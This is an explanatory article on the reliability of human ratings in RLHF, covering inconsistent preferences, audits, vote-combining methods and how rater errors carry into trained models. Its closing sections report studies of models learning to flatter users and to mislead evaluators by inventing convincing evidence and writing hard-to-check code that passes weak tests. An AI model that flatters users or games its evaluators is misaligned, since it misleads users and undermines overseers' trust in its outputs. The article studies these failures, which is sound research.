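- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form another if the wording changed. The remedy is to ask a better question.
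- **Measurement artifact:** the answer comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a response that the rater didn't read.
- **Genuine preference:** the rater holds a real view, though it may not be fully settled. Only this kind is fully suitable for training.

Researchers propose testing what a rater's verdict reflects by changing things that shouldn't affect it. If she judges an identical item differently later, she may have no view. If her verdict changes when the item is reworded without changing its meaning, she may have formed it only when asked. If it changes when the answers swap places, she may be taking a shortcut. These tests can't detect raters who interpret "helpful" differently, so the researchers also suggest interviewing raters or checking whether different groups read the same items in different ways.

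### "Hello," rated 10, 50 and 100

To check whether people score the same item consistently, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 AI models. They looked for cases where one person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and classified each by hand.

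| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello," answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

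The greeting example is harder to interpret than it seems. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants saw up to four replies to an opening prompt, and the reply they scored highest decided which model they would talk to next. A plain greeting might therefore deserve 100 beside three worse replies and 10 beside three better ones. Participants also moved a slider without seeing the number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise, which could explain a difference of a few points but not one of 90.

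The 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The share of non-attitudes also depends partly on the method. The coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and decided that nobody could have one about greetings. This helps explain why all 18 cases with generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

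Wider counts of inconsistent ratings depend heavily on how the researchers match items. One table in the paper starts from 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs and another lists 24,138, apparently with the same thresholds for similarity and score difference. The larger figure may come from matching prompts but not replies. If so, it would include many pairs in which a rater sensibly scored a good reply above a bad one.

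### The same request in different words

To study rewording, the team used *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so the team searched for pairs of prompts with similar meanings and found seven. They judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in each of the other four.

On the equivalent pairs, raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the other pairs, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one 7.9% of the time. One person gave 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

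Carelessness probably explains only a small part of the reactor result. Ghafouri and colleagues say the dataset excluded anyone who failed attention checks. Also, only 5% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% on the reactor pair. A rater who guessed at random would have produced large gaps on both.

But the two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. As a group, people rated the first prompt 15 points higher than the second, perhaps because "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless than a plan to increase output. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate. A follow-up survey also found that some people rated reworded items very differently, but it had only 15 participants.

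### The 13-point gap and the flipped verdicts

The most striking results use another measure, the team's inconsistency ratio. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts of the same size. A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out.

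However, this measure doesn't test whether raters would repeat their ratings, and it can make a lenient rater look inconsistent. Suppose there are 20 prompts, ten of them about weapons. A strict rater gives all ten weapons prompts a score of 90 and the others a score of 10. Her ratings don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is 0. A lenient rater gives 90 only to the five worst weapons prompts and 10 to everything else. His ratio is about 1.4, worse than random, although he is drawing a sensible line. Both raters might repeat their own scores exactly a month later. *PluriHarms* makes this problem likely because it includes, by design, prompts ranging from innocent to extreme.

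The same problem affects the 18.6% of harm verdicts that reportedly flip when the inconsistent raters are removed. The team repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when the panels came only from the consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the inconsistent half. Only the sum of the two counts, 28, comes close to 18.6% of the prompts, so removing the inconsistent raters seems to change nearer 11% of the verdicts.

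Even that needs a comparison with panels drawn from a random half of the raters. Small panels' verdicts change easily, and *PluriHarms* uses mostly borderline prompts. If the consistent half is also stricter, some verdicts will flip for that reason alone. The result shows that the choice of raters matters for close cases, but not that the remaining raters were more accurate.

Age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures barely predicted who had a high ratio. The ratio varied more between themes than between people, so a developer might learn more by asking which themes produce erratic ratings than by asking which raters do.

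The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering or reweighting ratings in this way produces a better model. They also accept that RLHF works well in practice, perhaps because models learn robust patterns despite the noise or because the tests contain the same errors as the training data. Their argument best supports collecting repeat ratings, which would show how common the problem is.

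### Checking labels against reward models

When the original raters are no longer available, a researcher can compare their labels with other judges' choices. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic's 2022 data, using eight reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark. All eight agreed with the human label on 37% of comparisons. At most three agreed on 26%, including 7% where none did. Disagreement was more common in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data.

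A reward model can be wrong, so the team had three people review 160 of the comparisons. These reviewers could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Where the reviewers and all eight reward models rejected the original label, 64% of the labels looked like plain mistakes. In one case, the original rater had preferred a response that advised asking a dog what it wanted for Christmas over one that suggested a bed and toys. When the reviewers disagreed with each other, it was mostly because their standards or tastes differed. Many of the harmlessness comparisons offered two bad answers, which raters couldn't record when they had to choose one.

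Yeh and colleagues then used the reward models to clean the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained on the cleaned version won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original. But GPT-4 is not a fully independent judge, because some popular training data for reward models consists of its own ratings. The cleaning may have made the data more accurate, or just closer to GPT-4's ratings. A panel of reward models is best used to find labels that a person should check again.

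### Single ratings and pairwise choices

The format of the question can affect ratings as much as the item being rated. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers from the same Anthropic data, with two students judging each pair. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better answer or neither.

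| Comparison | Same verdict | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, separate scores | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, pairwise choice | 59% | 0.40 |
| Same student, scores and choice | 60% | 0.50 |

This study found that people agreed about as often when they scored answers as when they compared them, although developers often assume that comparing makes agreement easier. The last row is more troubling, since the students' own scores and comparisons gave the same verdict only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, and reversals made up just 12% of cases. Pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format usually didn't in the other, so few of those pairs were inherently ambiguous.

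The students never repeated a task in the same format, though, so they might have changed 40% of their verdicts even if the format had stayed the same. Their instructions also didn't define "quality".

### An audit an outsider could run

A university team or a regulator could audit a set of ratings without access to the trained model. It would need each rater's anonymous ID, the time of each verdict, the guidelines, and the order in which the answers appeared. It would also need the ratings the developer discarded, because removing dissenters raises measured agreement. The auditor should choose the test items and hide them among the raters' ordinary work.

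1. **Draw the sample.** Take 750 comparisons at random and divide them at random into three groups of 250.
2. **Repeat.** Send the first group back to the same raters, unchanged, at least a week later.
3. **Reorder.** Send the second group back with the two answers in swapped positions.
4. **Reword.** Send the third group back with the question or prompt in different words. Two people outside the project should first confirm that the meaning is the same. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete," for example, adds a new criterion.
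5. **Add easy items.** Mix in about 50 comparisons where one answer plainly belongs to a different prompt.
6. **Ask a second rater.** Send all 750 originals to someone else from the same pool.
7. **Check against the intended standard.** Send at least 100 to an expert if the ratings concern facts, or to the designers if they are meant to follow company policy.

The items repeated unchanged are the baseline. If raters change 15% of their verdicts on these, they should change about 15% on reworded items even if the wording has no effect, so only the excess over 15% is evidence that wording matters. The rewording test on *PluriHarms* had no such baseline. With 250 items per group, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 25%.

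These numbers are enough to judge a project but too small to judge each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15–20 repeats per person, but a rater whose true repeat rate is 80% could easily score between 65% and 95% on 20 items. About 100 repeats would narrow that range to 72–88%. Rare labels need more repeats. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrase in research papers, one annotator's use of the label "annoying" rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches. Only two of her 80 hidden repeats changed to that label, too few to show the drift.

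| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Raters fail easy items and change many verdicts on repeats | Carelessness or fatigue | Check pay, pace and hours |
| Raters pass easy items but change their minds on close ones | Weak preferences or none | Offer a tie option and collect more ratings |
| Rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does | Views formed on the spot, or wordings that aren't equivalent | Ask raters how they understood each version |
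| After the swap, raters keep choosing the same position | A habit of favoring one side | Randomize the order |
| Raters match themselves but not one another | Different knowledge, values or readings of the guidelines | Interview raters on both sides |
| Raters match themselves and one another but not the expert | A shared mistake | Correct the guidelines or hire people who know the subject |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add only $250, although expert checks would cost more. If the original raters have left, the auditor can pay new ones from the same source to judge each item twice. That would test the items and the guidelines, but not the people whose judgments trained the model.

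## Combining ratings that disagree

An audit can help explain why raters disagree, but the developer still has to turn their verdicts into training data for a reward model. Suppose three raters prefer the tenant's short answer and two prefer the long one. The developer can record the short answer as the winner, give some raters' votes more weight, or record the three-to-two split.

### When a majority vote helps

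Most projects with several ratings per item take a majority vote. If n raters judge independently, n is odd and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With five raters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 31%. It is 36% for four and 17% for all five, which adds up to 84%. With more raters, the figure climbs toward 100%.

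This calculation assumes that every item is equally hard. But raters might also average 70% by being right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them.

| Number of raters | Majority correct if all items are equally hard | Majority correct if a fifth of the items are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 13 | 94% | 81% |
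| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

When a fifth of the items are misleading, the majority's accuracy peaks at just under 81% and then falls back to 80% as raters are added, because a larger crowd is more likely to choose the wrong answer on those items. Agreement statistics don't reveal this. Two raters would agree on 66% of items in the misleading case and only 58% in the other, even though the majority is less accurate in the misleading case.

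Some real panels judge less accurately than their members. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a study in which art professionals estimated the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the panel's majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared assumption once for every member.

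AI models can share mistakes in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This comparison favors the single model a little, since nobody could have known which model was best without the answers.

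Majority vote also has trouble with rare labels. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) examines yes-or-no labels from equally skilled raters who make both kinds of mistake equally often. It proves that no other rule makes fewer errors than a majority vote, provided the rarer label's share of the items is larger than the raters' error rate. If raters are right 70% of the time, this condition requires the rarer label to cover more than 30% of the items.

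Safety labels often fail this condition. If 5% of answers are harmful and three of five such raters flag one, the chance that it is harmful is only 11%. The chance rises to 40% with four flags and 78% with five. In the proof, a missed harm and a false alarm count as equally bad, but a developer who considers a missed harm worse could still have a person recheck every answer that three raters flagged.

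### Weighting raters by skill

A majority vote gives the most and least accurate raters equal weight. Suppose Rater A is right 90% of the time, and Raters B and C are each right 60% of the time. A calls an answer harmful, and the other two call it harmless. If both labels are equally common, the odds that the answer is harmful are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the developer should use A's label.

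The difficulty is that a developer without correct answers doesn't know the raters' skill. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the raters' skill and the correct answers together. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reproduce the original example, in which a few anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The procedure, which *DAiSEE* (2016) used to label videos of people as bored, confused or engaged, has four steps:

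1. Choose a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority's.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers, and tabulate how often they give each label when each answer is correct.
3. Recalculate the chance of each answer for every item. To do this, multiply how common the answer is by the chance that each rater would have given their verdict if it were correct, then scale the results to add up to 1.
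4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The table in step 2 captures more than a rater's overall accuracy. If a rater flags almost everything, the method gives little weight to their "harmful" verdicts and a lot to their "harmless" ones. It can even use a rater who deliberately gives wrong answers, by reversing their verdicts.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on 12 simulated raters, two of them hostile. With five ratings per item, the method recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, against 87.3% for majority vote. When mediocre raters replaced the hostile ones, the method's lead over majority vote shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

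The method needs raters who judge some of the same items, and enough items per rater to estimate each rater's errors. Most preference data has too few ratings per item for this. Pairwise choices also lack fixed categories, because "the first answer is better" means something different for every pair. For such data, a developer can use a simpler version that estimates a single accuracy figure for each rater.

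A more serious problem is that the method infers skill from agreement with other raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose five raters judge 100 items, 40 of which depend on the tenant's deadline. Three raters share a false belief about the deadline and get those 40 wrong, while the other two know the law and get them right. All five are right on the other 60. Because the majority is wrong on the deadline items, step 2 rates the three mistaken raters as 100% accurate and the two correct ones as 60% accurate, when their real accuracy is 60% and 100% respectively. Each repetition then gives the two correct raters less influence.

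The developer can prevent this by having an expert answer some of the items and estimating the raters' skill by comparing their answers with the expert's. These items must include questions about the deadline, because all five raters would pass a set of easy gold questions.

### When the minority knows better

Prelec and colleagues found a way to identify some correct minority answers without an expert. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure.

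They also asked people to predict how others would vote. Those who voted yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who voted no expected to be outvoted, so "no" got more votes than predicted. The researchers' rule takes the idea behind Bayesian truth serum, a method for paying raters, and uses it to choose answers. It picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if that answer lost the vote.

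Prelec and colleagues tested this rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes.

A developer could try this rule on the tenant's question, because raters who know the deadline probably suspect that most of their colleagues will be misled by the friendly answer. But the rule needs enough raters per item to measure a vote share, so it is more practical for checking a few hundred suspicious items than for labeling a whole dataset.

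### What a single verdict leaves out

So far, we have assumed that each item has one correct answer. Many safety judgments may not have one, and two large datasets let researchers study how people differ.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) objected that safety data usually assumes a single correct label and ignores how views of safety differ between groups. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for balance across age and ethnic groups, and had them all judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and political content. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, while most labeling projects use only three to five raters. A companion set covers 990 conversations, with 60–70 ratings each from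 people in India and the United States.

With this many ratings, we can check how much a small panel's verdict depends on who happens to be on it. If 40% of the population finds a conversation unsafe, a majority of a random panel of five will call it unsafe about one time in three.

Aroyo and colleagues also found that agreement differed between ethnic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 raters, so these results are better evidence that groups can differ than that any particular group agrees most.

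PRISM covers more countries than DICES, but its raters overlap much less in what they rated. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. They gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, encouraged conversations about values and controversies, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites PRISM as showing that preferences are subjective and depend on context. However, participants had their own conversations, so two people's ratings may differ because they talked about different things. DICES is better for measuring disagreement about the same item, and PRISM for studying the range of things people want.

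Chua and colleagues asked how much a developer loses by choosing a single winning answer. They studied Malaysia because its communities may have different but reasonable answers to the same question. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three of them saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not.

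For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of raters, so choosing one winner would discard other acceptable answers. For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted some pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems, because it mainly reflects that people found most of the answers acceptable. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers.

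The study also didn't train a reward model. In ordinary RLHF, an answer that narrowly loses a comparison stays in the data and gets a slightly lower score. Still, a forced choice between two answers can't record that both were fine. A developer can easily fix this by asking raters whether each answer is acceptable as well as which one they prefer.

### Methods that keep disagreement

The simplest alternative to a single verdict is to train a model to predict the spread of opinion, for example that 60% of people would find an answer acceptable and 40% wouldn't. The developer can then distinguish an answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 from one that half rate 1 and half rate 5, though both average 3. This requires several ratings for at least some items. A three-to-two split among five raters is compatible with about 23% to 88% support in the population, so the model has to learn from patterns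 across many similar items. The predicted spread also doesn't show who objects, and the developer still has to decide how much objection is too much.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts how each individual rater would score a new comment for toxicity. It was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each scored from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. To use the model, a website operator specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit, averages the predicted scores within each one, and uses the median of those averages as the verdict.

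| What the model knew about each person | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Their groups | 0.81 |
| Their groups and their own past scores | 0.61 |

The standard model, which predicts one score for everyone, was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12. The jury model's average error for them was 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analyzed changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. This doesn't show the new decisions were better. Some would probably have changed even without a different jury, since two differently built models rarely agree on every borderline comment.

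The method needs an ID, a personal profile and a record of past ratings for every rater, which creates a privacy risk. It works badly for people on whom it has little data, and the researchers had to drop some jury seats because the dataset had too few people who fit the descriptions. The "jurors" never deliberate or see the comment. Gordon and colleagues warn that anyone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a company could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition.

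A developer could also train a separate reward model for each group. This needs enough ratings from every group and a reason to think the chosen groups matter. The jury results are a reason for caution, because knowing only people's groups gave less than a third of the improvement that came from knowing their past scores as well. The developer would also have to ask users which group they belong to or guess, and a wrong guess would give someone answers based on a stereotype.

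If all users must share one model, the developer can choose the answers that do best for the worst-served group. Chua and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method of this kind. Suppose the majority group is 80% of users:

| | Score from the majority | Score from the minority | Average over users | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Answer Y | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |

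Averaging the ratings favors X, while protecting the worst-served group favors Y. Protecting that group would allow a large loss for the majority in return for a tiny gain for the minority. It also gives great power to any small group that dislikes everything, even one that appears only because the data is noisy.

It also requires scores that can be compared between groups. Ordinary reward models don't provide these, because only the differences between their scores matter. Adding ten to all the minority's scores would make the majority look like the worst-served group without changing anyone's preferences. A developer needs a common reference point, such as the share of each group that finds an answer acceptable.

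All of these methods require choosing whose view prevails. Majority rule may be a fair way to choose when raters speak for the public, but Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when the losers of one vote have a chance to win others. A group that loses on every subject has more reason to ask for a different rule.

### When disagreement is just error

Some researchers argue that projects that collect subjective ratings should keep all of them, because no rater's response is more valid than another's. Kraus and Kroll object that people still misread questions, lose concentration and click the wrong button. They distinguish facts anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, from judgments that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. If two people count a name differently, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark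 is sexist, both may have good reasons, but the disagreement may also come from a mistake, such as skipping a line.

When raters disagree because some of them are guessing, keeping the spread of ratings preserves their mistakes. Suppose every attentive person agrees that instructions for poisoning a neighbor are harmful, but raters guess at random between "harmful" and "harmless" on a fifth of the items. The ratings will split 90% to 10%, and a model trained on that split will learn that one person in ten sees no harm in the instructions.

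A developer who knows the care level θ can correct for this. If q is the recorded share, the share among attentive raters is

(q − (1 − θ)/2) / θ

With θ = 0.8, the correction changes a recorded 90% to 100% and a recorded 70% to 75%. Easy items mixed into the work can provide an estimate of θ. The correction doesn't work when raters share a misunderstanding, because their ratings look the same as if they shared an opinion.

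Even DICES, a project designed to preserve disagreement, removed 15% of its raters, including people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Those who gave every conversation the same label were probably careless, because in-house experts judged about a fifth of the conversations to be extremely harmful. But removing them could also exclude someone who sincerely considers all chatbot talk harmless.

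### What to do with a disputed item

The right treatment depends on why raters disagree. A developer can work through the possibilities in this order:

1. **Discard the item if it is broken.** It might be garbled, or the two answers might be nearly identical. Difficulty alone is a bad reason to discard an item, because the remaining data will make the task look easier than it is. According to Gordon and colleagues, properly counting the labels of people outside the majority lowers the score of a toxicity classifier from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
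2. **Look up the answer if somebody can.** The tenant's deadline is in the law, so the developer shouldn't put it to a vote.
3. **Discuss the item if raters read the guidelines differently.** The raters can explain their readings, but whoever owns the policy should choose between them. The developer should then amend the guidelines and have raters judge similar items again.
4. **Weight the raters if there is a correct answer that is too expensive to check every time.** The weights should come from expert-checked items on the same subject. Without such items, a plain majority vote is simpler, and it at least doesn't reward raters for sharing a mistake.
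5. **Keep the split if attentive, well-informed raters still disagree about values.** If the model must nevertheless give one answer, the developer should choose the rule for combining votes before seeing which side each rule favors.

Whatever rule the developer uses to combine ratings, it should store each rater's original verdict with the final label. It can then apply a different rule later if the first one turns out to have favored a mistake that several raters made.

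## Tracing rater error into the trained model

Some mistakes will stay in the training data no matter how a developer combines ratings. The harm they do to the model depends more on whether they skew in the same direction than on how many there are.

### One comparison with careless or mistaken raters

Suppose careful raters prefer the tenant's short answer, which has the right deadline, 80% of the time. If the raters' care level is 0.7, they will choose it 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 71% of the time. A reward model fitted to enough of this data will still score the short answer higher, but by 0.90 points instead of 1.39. These gaps are the log-odds, ln(0.71/0.29) and ln(0.8/0.2).

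Now suppose everyone reads carefully, but 40% of the raters believe the wrong deadline and always choose the long, friendly answer. The others choose the short answer 80% of the time, so it wins only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.08 points lower than the long one. If those 40% had clicked at random, the short answer would have won 68%. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of raters would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

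Training then magnifies the gap. When the goal is the average reward minus β × KL, the ideal result is to multiply the model's starting odds of writing answer A instead of B by

e^((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1. With a lead of 0.90 points, the short answer becomes thousands of times as likely as the long one, so the careless raters did almost no harm. With a deficit of 0.08 points, the model gives the wrong deadline 69% of the time. In practice the model also generates many new answers during training, and the reward model may score some of them even higher for being friendlier, so training pushes the model toward whatever fooled the raters.

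Real carelessness can be worse than coin flips, because a tired rater may always pick the longer answer, which is a systematic error. Coin flips also shrink large gaps between scores the most. At a care level of 0.7, an answer that careful raters would choose 99% of the time leads by 1.7 points instead of 4.6, so a terrible answer may look only somewhat worse than a mediocre one.

### How much random noise training can survive

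*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how random errors in preference data affected small models of the time. A language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and a larger reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth, picked the better one in each pair. The researchers introduced errors into a chosen share of these choices, then trained the language model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

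When fewer than 30% of the verdicts were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the verdicts were wrong, and it did harm only when the verdicts were completely random. So when errors were random, the win rate did not drop sharply until the raters were close to guessing.

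The number of extra ratings needed to make up for errors probably explains the shape of this curve. A rater who is always right when attentive, but wrong on a share e of items overall, has a care level of 1 − 2e. Raising the error rate from 20% to 30% lowers the care level from 0.6 to 0.4, so by the 1/θ² rule it takes about 2.25 times as many ratings to get the same information. Raising it from 40% to 45% halves the care level from 0.2 to 0.1, so it takes about four times as many.

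Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 19–37% for crowdworkers, and Liu and colleagues mention rates above 20% in many datasets. Random errors at those rates would mostly fall in the part of the curve where they do little harm to the trained model. But such figures typically count every disagreement with a reference label, so they include mistakes that many raters share as well as random ones.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: errors equally likely on every pair, errors more common on close pairs, and errors made by adding random amounts to the answers' scores. All three did about the same harm at the same error rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't. That conclusion is too broad, because none of the errors consistently favored one kind of answer.

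*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) is a larger study with the same limitation, since it also used existing reward models in place of human raters. It reports more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two sets of prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data. The simulated raters had error rates from 5% to 38%, with more errors on pairs of answers close in quality. The researchers trained new reward models on these judgments, used each one to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and checked the quality of its picks.

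More errors led to worse picks, but how much worse depended on the method. The usual Bradley-Terry approach did best when fewer than 10% of the verdicts were wrong. With more errors, it was better to use a simpler approach, which trains a classifier to predict from one answer alone whether that answer won its comparison.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is true when a developer uses it to pick the best of 500 answers, but less true of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores affects how far training moves the model.

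### Do raters reward flattery?

The best-studied systematic error is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model correctly predicted the rater's choice from these features 71.3% of the time.

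Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, though raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can make even a small bias much larger. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, a 56% preference for one of two otherwise equal answers becomes a 92% preference in the trained model.

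Training on raters' judgments doesn't always increase flattery, because it also magnifies their preference for truth. As Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strictly with Claude 2's reward model, some forms of flattery increased and others decreased.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority judgment of human labelers on 92% of test items. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

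| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where voters strongly favored answers that endorsed bad moral claims. The 23.4-point gap is uncertain, though. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100, the true gap could be around 14 points higher or lower.

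Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model can learn to flatter users even when raters make no mistakes. If most of the users in a dataset are right, good raters will mostly choose answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. Adding more examples of users who are wrong might prevent this, but using better raters wouldn't.

Some flattery comes from the prompt rather than from ratings. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, the largest effect the researchers measured after training.

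### Models that convince without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could make a model better at fooling people. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The story model learned from a reward model based either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs had written only two or three simple tests each.

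People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a story question and ten minutes for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in answers people approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
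| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers themselves were barely more accurate, if at all. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed every test the evaluators thought of.

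In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this experiment. It cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the stories at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways of checking an argument.

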